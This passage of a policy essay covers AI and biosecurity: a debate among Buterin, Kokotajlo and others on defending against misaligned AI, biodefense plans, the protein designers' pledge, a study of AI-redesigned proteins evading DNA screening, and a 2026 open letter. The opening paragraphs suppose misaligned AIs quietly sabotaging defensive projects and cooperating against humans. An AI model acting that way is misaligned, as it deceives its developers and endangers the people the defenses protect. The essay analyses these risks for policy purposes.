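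But Kokotajlo denied that such a rival would exist. In his picture of 2028, the leading companies absorb or crush their competitors. Misaligned AIs then develop nearly all new technology, including the defenses meant to protect people from them, and can quietly leave out the parts that would work. Kokotajlo thought they could do this without being exposed, because an AI could help its company fund many impressive defensive projects except the few that mattered, and outsiders would never agree that the omission proved bad intent.

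He also worried about timing, because a friendly AI six months behind the leader would probably lose. He would feel more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier, but he expected the extra work of making an AI trustworthy would by itself set a company back more than that.

Buterin had examined each of the AI's weapons in turn and found that none was sure to work. Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, objected that a superintelligent AI would probably choose a better way to kill people than any specific plan humans can think of. He also doubted that having many AI companies would help, because they would all train their systems with similar methods on similar data.

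Yudkowsky, who said he had not yet read the essay, doubted that people would build defenses in time even if they could. He asked where to find the AI that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis, and why nobody had built it beforehand. He added that after COVID-19, governments had neither shut down gain-of-function research nor invested massively in fast defenses. President Trump's May 2025 order restricted such research, but it came more than five years after the pandemic began, which rather supports Yudkowsky's point about speed.

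Buterin also had some support from Tom Davidson, who studies fast AI progress at the research group Forethought. Davidson thought a six-month lag might matter little when physical infrastructure takes years to roll out. He also thought sabotage could backfire, because human experts could draw up their own list of the 50 best defensive projects, and the AI's makers would have grounds for suspicion if its list lacked a good one. He conceded that a company would be unlikely to take this much trouble. Lukas Finnveden raised a different problem, that several misaligned AIs might cooperate against people and share the gains. Karnofsky had made much the same argument in 2022 against hoping for a "balance of power". Davidson asked why one of those AIs wouldn't make a deal with humans instead and betray the others.

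The participants in this exchange disagreed about whether anyone trustworthy would still have a powerful AI when it mattered, not about whether clean air and early detection would hinder a pandemic. The answer depends on competition between companies and on progress in alignment. Events have moved somewhat in Buterin's direction on competition. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a sequel from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, contrasts the single dominant company of the original story with the state of the field at the start of 2026. But Kokotajlo had asked for trustworthy AI as well as close competition, and a closer race does not make any competitor's system trustworthy.

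Demski's objection is the hardest to answer. If a superintelligent AI can always find another route, no specific safeguard, such as an air filter or a check on DNA orders, is worth much against it. But an AI of roughly human ability, like the ones Karnofsky described, would have fewer alternatives and more reason to fear failure, so closing one path might stop or at least delay it.

A simpler answer to the objection about sabotage is to build the defenses early. An AI cannot sabotage the design of a respirator that was stockpiled before the AI existed. It could still plan around the stockpile or persuade officials to neglect it, but simple equipment depends much less on a friendly superintelligence than does the wearable device Buterin imagined, which would print and inject medicines as its owner needed them.

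### Plans that go beyond screening

The most detailed plans for such defenses came from people thinking about human attackers or pandemics in general. Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist, published his plan, *Delay, Detect, Defend*, with the Geneva Centre for Security Policy in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. Esvelt (2022) warned that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people might have the information to cause a pandemic on their own. He argued for delaying the spread and misuse of that ability while building systems that reliably detect an outbreak and prevent nearly all infections.

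Universal screening of DNA orders belongs to the first part of Esvelt's plan in *Delay, Detect, Defend*. The last part aims to eliminate the virus during an outbreak while people still have food, water, power, policing and healthcare, which requires protecting the workers who provide them. *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics*, a follow-up Esvelt wrote with Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues, called for protective equipment that people can trust, and for germicidal lights and ventilation in buildings.

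Snyder-Beattie's plan, published in October 2025 as *The Four Pillars*, also emphasizes keeping society running. He thinks attackers have a large cost advantage. The United States spent well over $1 billion on smallpox vaccine, roughly 10,000 times what he says it cost a researcher to make horsepox. But a pathogen has to enter a body to do harm, and it cannot get through a wall or a good filter. In his view, this gives defenders a lasting advantage against any disease, including one nobody has thought of yet.

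Snyder-Beattie's first pillar is protective equipment, mainly reusable rubber respirators. A typical one filters out 99% of particles, costs less than $50 and lasts more than ten years in storage. If two people both wear masks that also filter the air they breathe out, one particle in 10,000 gets from one to the other. He wants to give a respirator to every critical worker within 24 hours of an emergency, which might mean 12 to 45 million people in the United States. He suggests stockpiling 30 million for less than $500 million, which would require a price below about $17 each. He reports that some overseas manufacturers already claim to sell them for under $5.

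The second pillar is to make buildings safe enough for people to take their masks off. He would like a guidebook that would let a random group of people retrofit a building within two weeks, using materials on hand or from a stockpile, and cut their exposure to germs by a factor of at least 1,000. This is the least proven part of the plan. He calls the home-made version speculative and wants researchers to test it.

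Detection comes third, because people won't put on respirators until they know there is an outbreak. His target is to recognize any new pathogen at least a month before it has infected most of the world. If infections double every three days, they double ten times in a month and grow about 1,000-fold, so health officials would have to notice the disease when it had reached only 0.1% of people. The usual approach, testing for known diseases, would miss a new pathogen, so he favors sequencing all the genetic material in a sample.

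Vaccines and drugs are the fourth pillar and the eventual solution. Snyder-Beattie estimated that the first three pillars could provide widespread protection by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion. He has since discussed the subject for an audience on the right, on The Frontier's *Pox Populi with Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Charlie Petty, and Josh Wentzel*, a podcast from the Foundation for American Innovation. The topics included a "federalist approach" to stockpiling and why progress in biodefense is lagging.

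Someone who worries only about terrorists would want everything in these plans anyway. The reasons differ, though, and so does the value of each measure:

| Measure | Against a human attacker | Against a misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis screening | Stops or exposes people who need an outside supplier | Useful while the AI has to buy through human helpers; almost useless once it runs its own laboratories |
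| Respirators and safer buildings | Protect essential workers, whatever the pathogen | The same, and possibly a deterrent |
| Early detection | Gives time to respond and helps find the culprit | Makes a silent attack harder, if the AI does not control the detectors |
| Fast vaccines and drugs | End the outbreak | The same, if people can still develop and make them without the AI |
| AI advisers loyal to their users | Of minor use | Essential to Buterin's argument |

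Synthesis screening matters least in the world of AI 2027, where the attacking AI runs much of the world's industry by 2030. It matters more in Karnofsky's scenario, where AIs start with money and human accomplices but no factories. The misalignment camp can therefore support screening sincerely without ranking it very high. Buterin's reply does not mention screening. He prefers defenses that "armor the sheep" to those that "hunt down all the wolves", and screening partly fits the second description because it checks buyers and reports flagged orders to the FBI. Kokotajlo disagreed with Buterin's preference, writing that societies deal with murder by catching murderers because giving everyone body armor would not be feasible.

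Snyder-Beattie told Wiblin that most of his budget still goes to prevention, including better DNA screening and guardrails on AI models. He called these "common-sense things that basically everyone agrees would be good". That is nearly true of screening, but guardrails were contested, as the fight over California's SB 1047 had shown a year earlier.

### Buying time

Snyder-Beattie describes his four pillars as "a plan to buy time" to develop medical treatments. He does not offer them as a solution to misaligned AI. He puts the chance of a biological catastrophe that threatens human survival at 1 to 3%, and accepts that someone might reasonably put the risk of extinction from AI at 30%. He works on biology because few people do and he thinks the problem is tractable.

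Buterin has more faith in defense than anyone else in the exchange, but he still thinks other precautions are needed. According to the summary of his 2024 interview, he rejected a slowdown or pause in AI. But in July 2025 he wrote that slowing down superintelligent AI "is still good", and that its arrival would be less risky in ten years than in three. He suggested a treaty on the most advanced computing hardware and insisted that armed forces must not be exempt. He also continued to support alignment research and rules that make AI laboratories more open about their work.

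Kokotajlo gives defense a smaller role. He would accept some misalignment in weaker systems, but he called it "very much not OK if the world's most powerful AIs are misaligned", and he wants countries to govern the development of such systems together. His group, the AI Futures Project, explained in its 2026 sequel that 2027 had been the team's most likely year for superhuman AI, not its median forecast, but it still considered a very fast takeoff "highly plausible". Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, went further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), where they called for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. On that view, respirators are worth having for ordinary pandemics but are largely irrelevant to the risk from AI.

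Buterin argued that hostility to open-weights models becomes more dangerous if safety depends on nobody getting too far ahead, since other people need capable AI to defend themselves. Kokotajlo replied, "I agree with this actually". Many people in the misuse camp would dislike this position. Another participant, Yonathan Arbel, pointed out that users were already stripping the safeguards from open models. Buterin's answer is to spread the defenses along with the technology. A biosecurity specialist might support all the filters and sensors he proposes and still want the most capable models kept closed.

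## The protein designers' pledge of 2024 and the 2025 test of screening software

The scientists who build AI tools for biology have had to decide for themselves how much of their work to keep open. Many of them design proteins, the molecules that carry out most of the functions of living cells. The order of the amino acids in a protein chain largely determines how it folds and what it does. A designer uses AI to find a sequence that should fold into a useful shape, perhaps for an enzyme or a vaccine, then orders DNA that encodes it and has cells make the protein. Protein designers therefore have a stake in both halves of the dispute, because they give away the kind of software that people worried about misuse would like to restrict, and they regularly buy DNA from the companies that screen it.

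### Ten commitments

In October 2023 the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington held a summit on AI safety. According to UW Medicine's *Institute for Protein Design holds AI safety summit*, academics met there with people from industry, philanthropy and government, including the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. GeekWire (2024) reported that the organizers modeled the summit on the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists drew up safety guidelines for their own DNA-splicing experiments.

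The organizers published the result, *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI* (2024), on March 8, 2024. UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development* (2024) reported that more than 100 senior scientists from over 20 countries had signed at the launch. A week later, *A global commitment to the responsible development of AI tools* (2024), from the association of protein-design laboratories Rosetta Commons, gave the number as 154, but this seems to have included people who had only declared support. By April 2025 there were 186 signatories.

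The signers included the Harvard geneticist George Church, Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz, and David Baker, who directs the institute and shared the Nobel Prize in chemistry later in 2024. Brian Hie and Patrick Hsu, who led the development of the DNA-designing model Evo, also signed. No Google DeepMind researchers signed at first, but two did later.

The signatories promised to buy synthetic DNA only from providers that can show they follow the industry's standard screening practices. The drafters suggested that scientists could share a list of such providers, make screening a condition of publication, or support policies that require it. Signatories also promised to help improve screening, for instance by building better detection software or joining secure tests that look for gaps.

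Most of the other commitments concern the designers' own work. Signatories would avoid research likely to cause overall harm, help respond to outbreaks, and report colleagues whose conduct worried them. They would also assess their software before releasing it and limit the release if they found a serious risk they could not resolve.

### Why designers accepted the duty

The statement justifies screening by noting that a protein designed on a computer cannot hurt anyone until somebody makes it. Its signatories could therefore call DNA synthesis the key checkpoint for their field and still say that the benefits of sharing their methods "strongly outweigh potential risks". They added that nobody should overstate those risks or use them as an excuse to limit open science.

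In a post that DailyAI quoted, Yann LeCun wrote that governments should control the synthesis machines and their firmware, "not the AI research itself". He joined a separate list of supporters, which was open to anyone and carried no duty to follow the commitments. Still, he endorsed a pledge in which designers agree to hold back software that is too dangerous to release, which is a limit on AI research. The same list included an employee of Hugging Face, the chief executive of Twist Bioscience and the director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

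Most large suppliers already screened orders, so a laboratory that used one of them could sign without changing where it bought DNA. Seven weeks after the pledge, OSTP published its Framework, which set much the same condition for federally funded research. The pledge then added little for American professors with federal grants, but it mattered more for signatories abroad and for companies without federal money.

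Baker and Church went further than the statement in a January 2024 commentary in *Science*, which the Institute for Protein Design's *David Baker and George Church call for enhanced controls on DNA synthesis* (2024) excerpts. They wanted every synthetic gene sequence recorded in repositories that investigators would search only in an emergency. The statement contains no such proposal, perhaps because fewer people would have signed it if it had called for a permanent record of every order. Baker later signed the June 2026 letter for mandatory screening.

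### A promise nobody seems to have checked

There appears to be no public audit of what the signatories buy. The organizers told GeekWire at the start that they did not intend to enforce the commitments, and the text leaves it to each signatory to find a suitable way to carry them out. Ian Haydon, the institute's head of communications, called implementation "the next and most important step".

An auditor would need purchasing records from nearly 200 laboratories and a definition of "industry-standard" screening, which the statement does not give. EBRC (2025), the engineering biology consortium that commented on President Trump's order, similarly argued that officials can judge a supplier's compliance only on duties that are clearly defined, measurable and covered by an existing test. The government's public list of approved suppliers should make purchases easier to check, at least for scientists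 with federal grants.

Designers did keep meeting, as they had also pledged to do. Rosetta Commons (2025) described a public comment on the safety of biological AI models that drew on a survey and on discussions at the field's American and European conferences. In January 2025, the association and several partners, including Sentinel Bio and the vaccine funder CEPI, renewed their commitment to the principles (Rosetta Commons, *Biodesign in Focus*, 2025). Participants in a workshop the same month asked for screening that would be robust to AI-designed sequences (*Responsible Biodesign Workshop*). They already had evidence that such sequences could evade existing screening.

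### Testing the checkpoint

Two signatories, Horvitz and his Microsoft colleague Bruce Wittmann, led a test of the safeguard the pledge depended on. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues asked whether someone could use open-source design software to disguise a dangerous protein from the programs that check DNA orders. *Science* published their study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, in October 2025.

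Most screening software checks for resemblance to known dangerous sequences, but quite different chains of amino acids can fold into similar shapes. A design tool might therefore produce a version of a toxin that still works but whose sequence no longer closely resembles the original.

The team used computers to generate more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern, then ran the sequences through four screening tools. Some of the tools could not reliably detect the variants, and their developers wrote patches. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues reported in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, a December 2024 preprint, that the patched tools caught an average of 97% of the variants that computer measures rated more likely to work like the natural protein.

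The patched tools still missed an average of about three in a hundred of these variants, and that average does not show how the weakest tool performed. They missed a larger share of the other variants, which matters less if those would not work anyway. Even when the software misses a variant, the supplier has to approve the customer.

Nobody made any of the redesigned toxins or viral proteins. The researchers judged them by predicted structure, and a protein can have a plausible predicted shape without working. The test therefore showed a weakness in the software, but not that an attacker could have exploited it to obtain a working weapon. A later laboratory study used harmless proteins as stand-ins. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) took some reassurance from that study, because current design tools may not be able to change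 a protein enough to evade updated software while keeping it functional.

### Repair before publication

Wittmann and Horvitz borrowed a practice from computer security, where a person who discovers a flaw tells the software's makers privately and gives them time to fix it. Announcing the weakness immediately would have alerted attackers while suppliers were still exposed. The pair worked with screening companies, DNA suppliers and biosecurity specialists, several of whom became co-authors. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* noted that companies had shipped their fixes before the *Science* paper appeared.

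The team also kept the sensitive data and methods out of the published paper. In Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, Horvitz said that IBBIS, the non-profit behind the Common Mechanism, holds this material in tiers by how hazardous it is. Researchers who want access must say who they are and why they need it, and those IBBIS approves sign an agreement on how they will use the material. *Science* accepted these terms, although the journal normally expects authors to share their data.

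This arrangement is better than keeping a test entirely unpublished, because outsiders can apply to check the results. But IBBIS, which decides who gets access, is not disinterested, because the study's second author, Tessa Alexanian, works there. A scientist who suspected the team of exaggerating the danger or the success of the repair would have to ask her employer for the evidence.

The protein designers' 2024 statement emphasizes openness but allows this kind of secrecy, saying that people who test security should avoid "creating roadmaps for misuse". The restrictions covered the test but not the design tools, which remained available to anyone. The team treated the flaw as one for the screening companies to repair.

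### What the test did to the agreement

A defender of open weights can cite the repair as support for relying on defenses outside the model. Researchers found a danger that came from open software, and the companies downstream largely fixed it without anyone withdrawing the software. Someone worried about misuse will point out that the danger existed because the tools were open, and that the next person to find such a gap may not report it. Both have reason to want better screening, but they will disagree about whether it is enough.

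David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, was worried. He told NPR, in WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, that the work was laudable but left people wondering how to get ahead of an accelerating "freight train". More reassuringly, the same article reported that Twist Bioscience had referred orders to law enforcement fewer than five times in ten years. This suggests that very few people try to buy dangerous DNA from a large supplier that screens orders, but it is much weaker evidence about people who might choose a supplier that doesn't.

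The repair also showed that competitors and a technology company could fix the safeguard together without a law requiring it. But the people involved were already inclined to cooperate. At least five of the study's twelve authors had signed or publicly supported the designers' pledge, and two of them, James Diggans of Twist and Kevin Flyangolts of the screening company Aclid, later signed the June 2026 FAI letter. The patches also help only where suppliers install them.

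The test also made screening software look like a continuing expense rather than a one-time purchase. Integrated DNA Technologies, which employs one of the study's authors, listed continuous testing against new AI-made variants among the study's recommendations and said governments should fund the research and regular assessments. The Hindustan Times article argued that each assessment should have an expiry date, that screening tools should be retested as methods change, and that the agency helping suppliers should not also grade them. AI developers pay for little of this, although progress in their field makes the software go out of date. NSTM-6 requires NIST to test screeners, but only if it has the money.

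### How long the repair will hold

Wittmann's team returned to the question in July 2026 with shorter stretches of DNA, which give software less information to use. They tested the four patched tools on 5,505 redesigned proteins of concern and 1,036 harmless sequences. Two tools worked well without further changes on stretches as short as 50 nucleotides, the length that the 2024 Framework would have required from October 2026. Of the other two, one missed too many dangerous sequences and one flagged too many harmless ones, but newer versions of both did better.

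The team concluded that the patched tools would probably catch even a determined adversary who used today's common design software. But they expect software that looks for resemblance to fail if AI learns to design working proteins that are almost nothing like natural ones. They also found that a tool can do well against familiar threats but less well against redesigned ones, so a supplier choosing a tool may have to decide which to guard against. A government test that used only natural sequences would not reveal the difference.

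In November 2026 a team led from Ben-Gurion University in Israel reported in *Nature Communications* that it had found another gap in screening, and presented an algorithm that closed the gap in its tests. The team gave its test data to international bodies that write screening standards, according to *Israel phát triển công cụ ngăn việc lợi dụng ADN tổng hợp*, a report by the Vietnamese news outlet Tin Tức.

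The obvious next step is to judge a sequence by what it would do. *Beyond sequence similarity*, a 2026 proposal, recommends starting with toxins, whose effects are the easiest to predict, and then moving on to more complicated ways of causing disease. It argues that an AI system could learn the physical and biochemical constraints that proteins must obey to work. Wittmann and colleagues agree on the aim, but they reported in July that no such screener was ready for use, and they do not know whether one could ever judge a heavily redesigned sequence from 50 nucleotides alone. The team behind SecureDNA, a free screening system, writes in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* that screening may keep credible pandemic agents out of most people's reach for many years, but that advances in protein design "will gradually undermine its effectiveness".

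Design tools could also make screening easier. Google DeepMind has developed SynthID Bio, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* presents as a proof of concept for watermarking AI-designed proteins. *Google встроила водяные знаки прямо в структуру белков, созданных ИИ* (2026), a Russian report, explains how it works with ProteinMPNN, a program from Baker's laboratory that chooses a protein's amino acids one at a time. At each step SynthID Bio picks out an amino acid using a secret key, and ProteinMPNN uses it only if it suits the protein. A supplier with the key can later calculate whether these amino acids appear more often than they would by chance.

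The mark is meant to identify trusted designers. Universities and large biotechnology companies would hold keys, and a supplier would examine a sequence more closely if it seemed to come from AI but had no recognized mark. Watermarks on open software are usually weak because they can be removed, but an attacker would gain little by removing this one. But the method has trouble with very short proteins and does not yet work with every kind of design program. It could also cause more delays for honest designers at institutions too small to have a key.

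If dangerous sequences become harder for software to recognize, suppliers will have to rely more on what they know about the buyer. Edward You represented the FBI when officials wrote the 2010 screening guidance. In *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), he recalled that they had to consider both what people were ordering and their intent, but did much less about intent. If he could do it again, he said, he would also invite people who understand logistics and how companies deal with their customers.

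## The June 2026 open letter for mandatory screening

The protein designers made their pledge voluntarily, and the companies patched their screening software voluntarily too. On June 3, 2026, several of the same people and the heads of four competing AI companies signed an open letter urging American legislators to make synthesis screening mandatory.

Two Washington think tanks, the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) and the Institute for Progress (IFP), organized the letter. *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described FAI as conservative-leaning and IFP as nonpartisan. IFP's earlier report on screening, *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*, made five recommendations to the federal government and argued that American companies' dominance of the market would let the United States lead and prompt other countries to act.

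### The requests

The letter has fewer than 500 words, and its signatories agreed on much less than a law would have to settle:

| Subject | What the signatories want | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Orders | Suppliers check requests for sequences of concern | Who defines those sequences, and the shortest length to check |
| Customers | Suppliers verify that a customer is legitimate before shipping | What a customer has to show |
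| Records | Suppliers record orders and sequence data for biosecurity investigations | How long they keep the data, and who may search it |
| Synthesis machines | Manufacturers make the same checks | What happens to machines already in laboratories |
| Congress | A law in the current session | Which bill, which enforcer and what penalties |
| States | Consider rules based on existing federal and industry guidelines | Whether those rules would end once Congress acted |

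If screening misses a dangerous order, or several orders look harmless until someone combines them, records let investigators trace the orders to the buyer. The signatories also expect the records to deter buyers who know about them. The letter does not mention the central repositories that David Baker, one of the signatories, had proposed in 2024. It limits the records' purpose to "legitimate biosecurity investigations", a phrase that anyone worried about surveillance would want Congress to define.

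*Tech giants warn AI safety gaps could hand bioweapons to bad actors* (Iraola Iribarren, 2026) compares the letter with the European Commission's proposed Biotech Act, which included a duty to report suspicious orders. The signatories did not ask for such a duty. Europe had no law on these purchases either, and the Commission complained that differing national rules were unfair to companies and weakened prevention.

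The request to the states fits poorly with the letter's call for one national standard. Its drafters seem to have hoped that states would copy the same existing guidelines and so end up with similar rules. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, who signed the letter as chief executive of the DNA maker Ansa Biotechnologies, gave California credit for considering its own bill but warned that a patchwork of state rules would be "difficult to administer and easy to route around".

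### What the signatories had to believe about AI

The letter starts with the old concern that someone could build a virus from ordered DNA, and it presents AI as a reason to act sooner. It cites AI's strong results on virology questions but calls the evidence on present threats "genuinely mixed". It describes only "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons will meaningfully erode.

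The next sentence probably did the most to widen the list of signatories: "Support for screening does not depend on any particular view of AI". The signatories were openly stating that they had differences, which people in an incompletely theorized agreement usually leave unspoken. A reader who found Hong's laboratory trial reassuring could accept the word "mixed", and one who expected the next trial to go the other way could point to the trend. The signatories accepted that the trend was "hard to dispute", so even the skeptics among them conceded that the risk might grow.

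News reports often dropped this caution. The headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez's Fortune article said the executives warned that AI was making bioweapons "too easy to design and create". Mint's *AI is making bioweapons easier to design* reported that they cited evidence that AI systems "are eroding" the old barriers. The Wall Street Journal article reprinted as Mint's *Top AI CEOs Call for Law Protecting Against Biological Weapons* was more careful, saying that AI was magnifying an old worry in the biotechnology industry. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei Agree for Once* went further, pointing out that the main request has nothing to do with AI. Readers who saw only the more alarming accounts could easily have thought that well-known skeptics had changed their minds.

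### Who signed

On June 4, FAI published 68 names on its own website. The letter's separate site, which FAI ran with IFP, had 69 that day because it also listed Piers Millett of the screening non-profit IBBIS. By June 13 there were 88 names on the list that FAI and IFP maintained, sorted as follows:

| Organizers' heading | June 4 | June 13 | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech | 20 | 20 | Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Sayash Kapoor |
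| Nucleic acid synthesis industry | 11 | 11 | Emily Leproust, Jason Gammack |
| Life sciences and biotechnology | 19 | 19 | David Baker, Kevin Esvelt, Tom Inglesby |
| National security and policy | 19 | 21 | Christine Wormuth, Lawrence Lessig, Dean Ball |
| Additional signatories | None | 17 | Richard Ebright, Beth Cameron |
| Total | 69 | 88 | |

The technology group is the most mixed. Eleven of its 20 members work for the largest AI companies or for the OpenAI Foundation. They include Altman of OpenAI, Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. Three others are known for defending or building open models. Aviya Skowron is head of policy at EleutherAI, Nathan Lambert writes the newsletter Interconnects and has helped to train open models, and Ben Brooks used to run public policy at Stability AI, which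 released a popular open image generator. Kapoor signed as a co-author of *AI Snake Oil*, a book about inflated claims for AI, and of the essay "AI as Normal Technology".

The 11 DNA industry names on the list come mostly from three companies, with four from Twist Bioscience, three from Ansa and one from ATUM. The other three people work for a remotely operated laboratory, a screening-software company and IBBIS. By June 13, two people from another DNA company, Ribbon Bio, and a scientist at Integrated DNA Technologies had also signed. Nobody from GenScript or Eurofins, both large suppliers, had signed by then. Nobody from a company that mainly makes benchtop synthesizers seems to have signed either, although the letter's proposals would put duties on such companies.

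Many biosecurity specialists signed the letter. Inglesby directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, and Wormuth, a former secretary of the Army, runs the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). Gerald Parker handled biosecurity in Trump's White House, and Cameron did similar work for Biden. Ebright, a chemist at Rutgers, and Andrew Noymer, who studies population health at the University of California, Irvine, are both connected with Biosafety Now, which campaigns for tighter control of dangerous pathogen research. Their concern doesn't depend on AI and is close to the one behind Trump's May 2025 order.

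The policy writers who signed include Abigail Ball, who runs the conservative group American Compass, and Alex Tabarrok, a libertarian-leaning economist at George Mason University. Lessig, a liberal law professor at Harvard, also signed, as did Tristan Harris, who became known for criticizing social media and now also warns about AI. The Wall Street Journal reported that the organizers described the issue as a rare source of agreement among libertarians, progressives, researchers and rival executives.

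That description is fair, but the 88 signatures are not all independent. Five of the signatories work for the two organizers or FAI's sister organization, and several others work for groups that share a major donor. Personal connections may also have helped gather signatures. Berkman Klein's *An Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026) listed Lessig, Brooks and Kapoor as signatories with ties to that Harvard research center. Still, a shared donor or mutual friend can hardly explain a list that includes the heads of Stripe, Anthropic and American Compass.

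### Who is missing

The best-known AI ethics researchers, including Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell, Alex Hanna and Meredith Whittaker, had not signed the letter by June 13. Neither had Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares, Daniel Kokotajlo or Yoshua Bengio, who are among the most prominent people warning about misaligned AI.

The trade magazine Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News was therefore generous when it described the support as running from company heads to "AI skeptics and safety organizations". Its article, GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), reproduced the letter with a short introduction that promoted screening as "both pro-AI and pro-safety" and gave a contact address for the campaign. Kapoor is a skeptic, but nobody on the list represents MIRI, the Center for AI Safety or the Future of Life Institute, the safety organizations most readers would think of first.

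The absence of a signature is very weak evidence of what someone thinks, because the organizers did not publish the names of the people they invited, and a busy person can miss an email. Bengio did not sign the June letter, but he had signed NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks at the Convergence of AI*, along with Esvelt, Cameron and James Diggans of Twist, who all signed both. Yann LeCun did not sign the letter either, although he had argued that governments should control synthesis machines instead of AI research, which is close to what the signatories asked for. There is no comparable evidence of Gebru's or Bender's views.

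The list includes people who take loss of control seriously. Amodei has written about it at length, and Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, works on AI safety at OpenAI. Helen Toner, who now leads a security research center at Georgetown, joined between June 4 and June 13. She was one of the OpenAI board members who dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he is also on the list.

### Why the list could be so broad

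The signatories do not call for any requirements on AI models, such as tests before release, limits on open weights, or monitoring of what users ask. Skowron and Lambert therefore did not have to accept a restriction on open models to sign alongside executives who keep their best models closed, nor did those executives have to accept a new duty.

Some signatories of the June letter would have found an open letter from February 2026 harder to sign. Iraola Iribarren reported that researchers from Johns Hopkins, Oxford, Stanford and elsewhere had asked for controls on a small subset of new biological data that could help AI systems design dangerous viruses. They wanted data providers to verify users and keep audit logs. These controls would affect what developers can train on, and a scientist who publishes everything might object to them while supporting checks on DNA orders.

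DNA suppliers would bear most of the costs of the June proposal, and the big ones already pay them. Gammack wrote that screening is expensive, delays some orders and occasionally forces a company to turn away revenue, while a supplier that skips it "may win the order". He therefore has a commercial interest in a law that would make his competitors screen too.

According to Quartz (2026), The Wall Street Journal found that opponents of mandatory screening think deciding which sequences are dangerous is subjective, and fear that compliance could burden smaller companies. The objection about cost is more serious for a law of this kind. The new expense would fall on companies that do not yet screen, and they had no obvious representative among the signatories.

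### Whether AI companies were regulating someone else

Quiroz-Gutierrez opened his report by noting that the executives wanted safeguards against "a threat that their own technology has helped create". Critics can object that AI developers say their products may help terrorists, then ask Congress to place the legal duty to screen on companies that sell DNA. Kapoor had accepted part of this objection when he and Arvind Narayanan wrote that AI developers have a moral duty to bear some of the cost of downstream safeguards.

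The companies can reply that they accept other duties. Gizmodo reported that on June 2, the day before the letter appeared, OpenAI published a plan for federal vetting of AI models that was stricter than the one in a recent order from President Trump. Altman met Senator Bernie Sanders, a fierce critic of AI, the following day. Gizmodo suspected that these steps were meant to make the company and its leader look responsible. Even if they were, OpenAI was asking for rules on AI models as well as on DNA suppliers. Stewart, who wanted safeguards on both models and DNA synthesis, had earlier noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were strengthening their own safeguards.

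This reply is only partly convincing. Most of the companies' biological safeguards were still voluntary in June 2026, despite California's SB 53. The signatories thought voluntary screening by DNA suppliers was no longer enough, which raises the question of whether voluntary safeguards are enough for AI developers. A white paper does not bind OpenAI in the way that a screening law would bind Twist. But none of this is a reason to reject a screening law, which could be worth having even if some of its supporters should also be regulated.

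### One safeguard among several

Several signatories wanted measures beyond the mandatory screening they had called for in the letter. Wormuth wrote the day after signing that she considered screening practical and effective because it acts where "digital ideas become physical reality", but that it is "not the only guardrail we should rely on". She wants several layers of defense, including managed access, which means limiting who can use the riskiest tools or data. Many scientists who publish their software openly would resist such limits on their own software. Wormuth also hoped that the United States and China would put biosecurity high on the agenda of their planned talks about AI.

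Gammack's additions are more technical. He wrote that "regulation alone will not be enough" and, like Wittmann's team, wants software that judges a sequence by what it would do. He also wants objective standards for judging customers, since suppliers now sometimes rely on personal judgment to decide whether someone has a good reason to buy a sequence of concern. Finally, he wants audits and penalties, which the letter doesn't mention, because he thinks a regulation without them is only a voluntary guideline.

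Other signatories gave simpler explanations. Diggans told Wired that a company that can make DNA should understand "what you're making and who you're making it for". Brooks, quoted by Berkman Klein, admitted that the letter brought together "unusual bedfellows" but called the issue important and tractable, and hoped it would "spur progress on the Hill".

Dean Ball, a senior fellow at FAI, had a more personal reason. He had worked on the revised screening rules in the Trump administration, and by June they were nine months late. He wrote that he did not know what had happened to them after he left, and that "Congress acting is better anyway". He also expected AI's biological abilities to jump soon, so his reasons were more urgent than the letter's wording.

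### Reception in Washington

The organizers were trying to overcome ignorance more than opposition. Will Poff-Webster, a former Senate staffer, recalled that when he raised AI's biological risks with people in Congress, they often replied, "What? AI might be able to do that?" Joshua Monrad of Sentinel Bio found that people were astounded that screening was not already the law. A letter from famous executives is a good way to inform such people, because it attracts press coverage that a technical report on DNA orders would not. It is less useful for persuading a legislator who knows the subject and objects to the cost.

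The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which had asked Congress for a federal enforcer the year before, promoted the letter in its newsletter that week. NSCEB (2026) described the 69 signatories as "AI and national security leaders", which left out the DNA companies that would have to do the screening. Mint reported that policy advocates saw the executives' backing as a significant help to the Senate bill that Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar had introduced in February.

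On June 24, three weeks after the letter appeared, Senator Jon Ossoff cited it in the first footnote of his inquiry to the White House about the overdue framework. He warned that some suppliers may not screen customers thoroughly or keep records of past orders, and he asked for safeguards that include "both screening and traceability processes" (Senator Ossoff's office, 2026). He thus took up the letter's request for records as well as its better-known request for screening.

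## The screening bills in Congress

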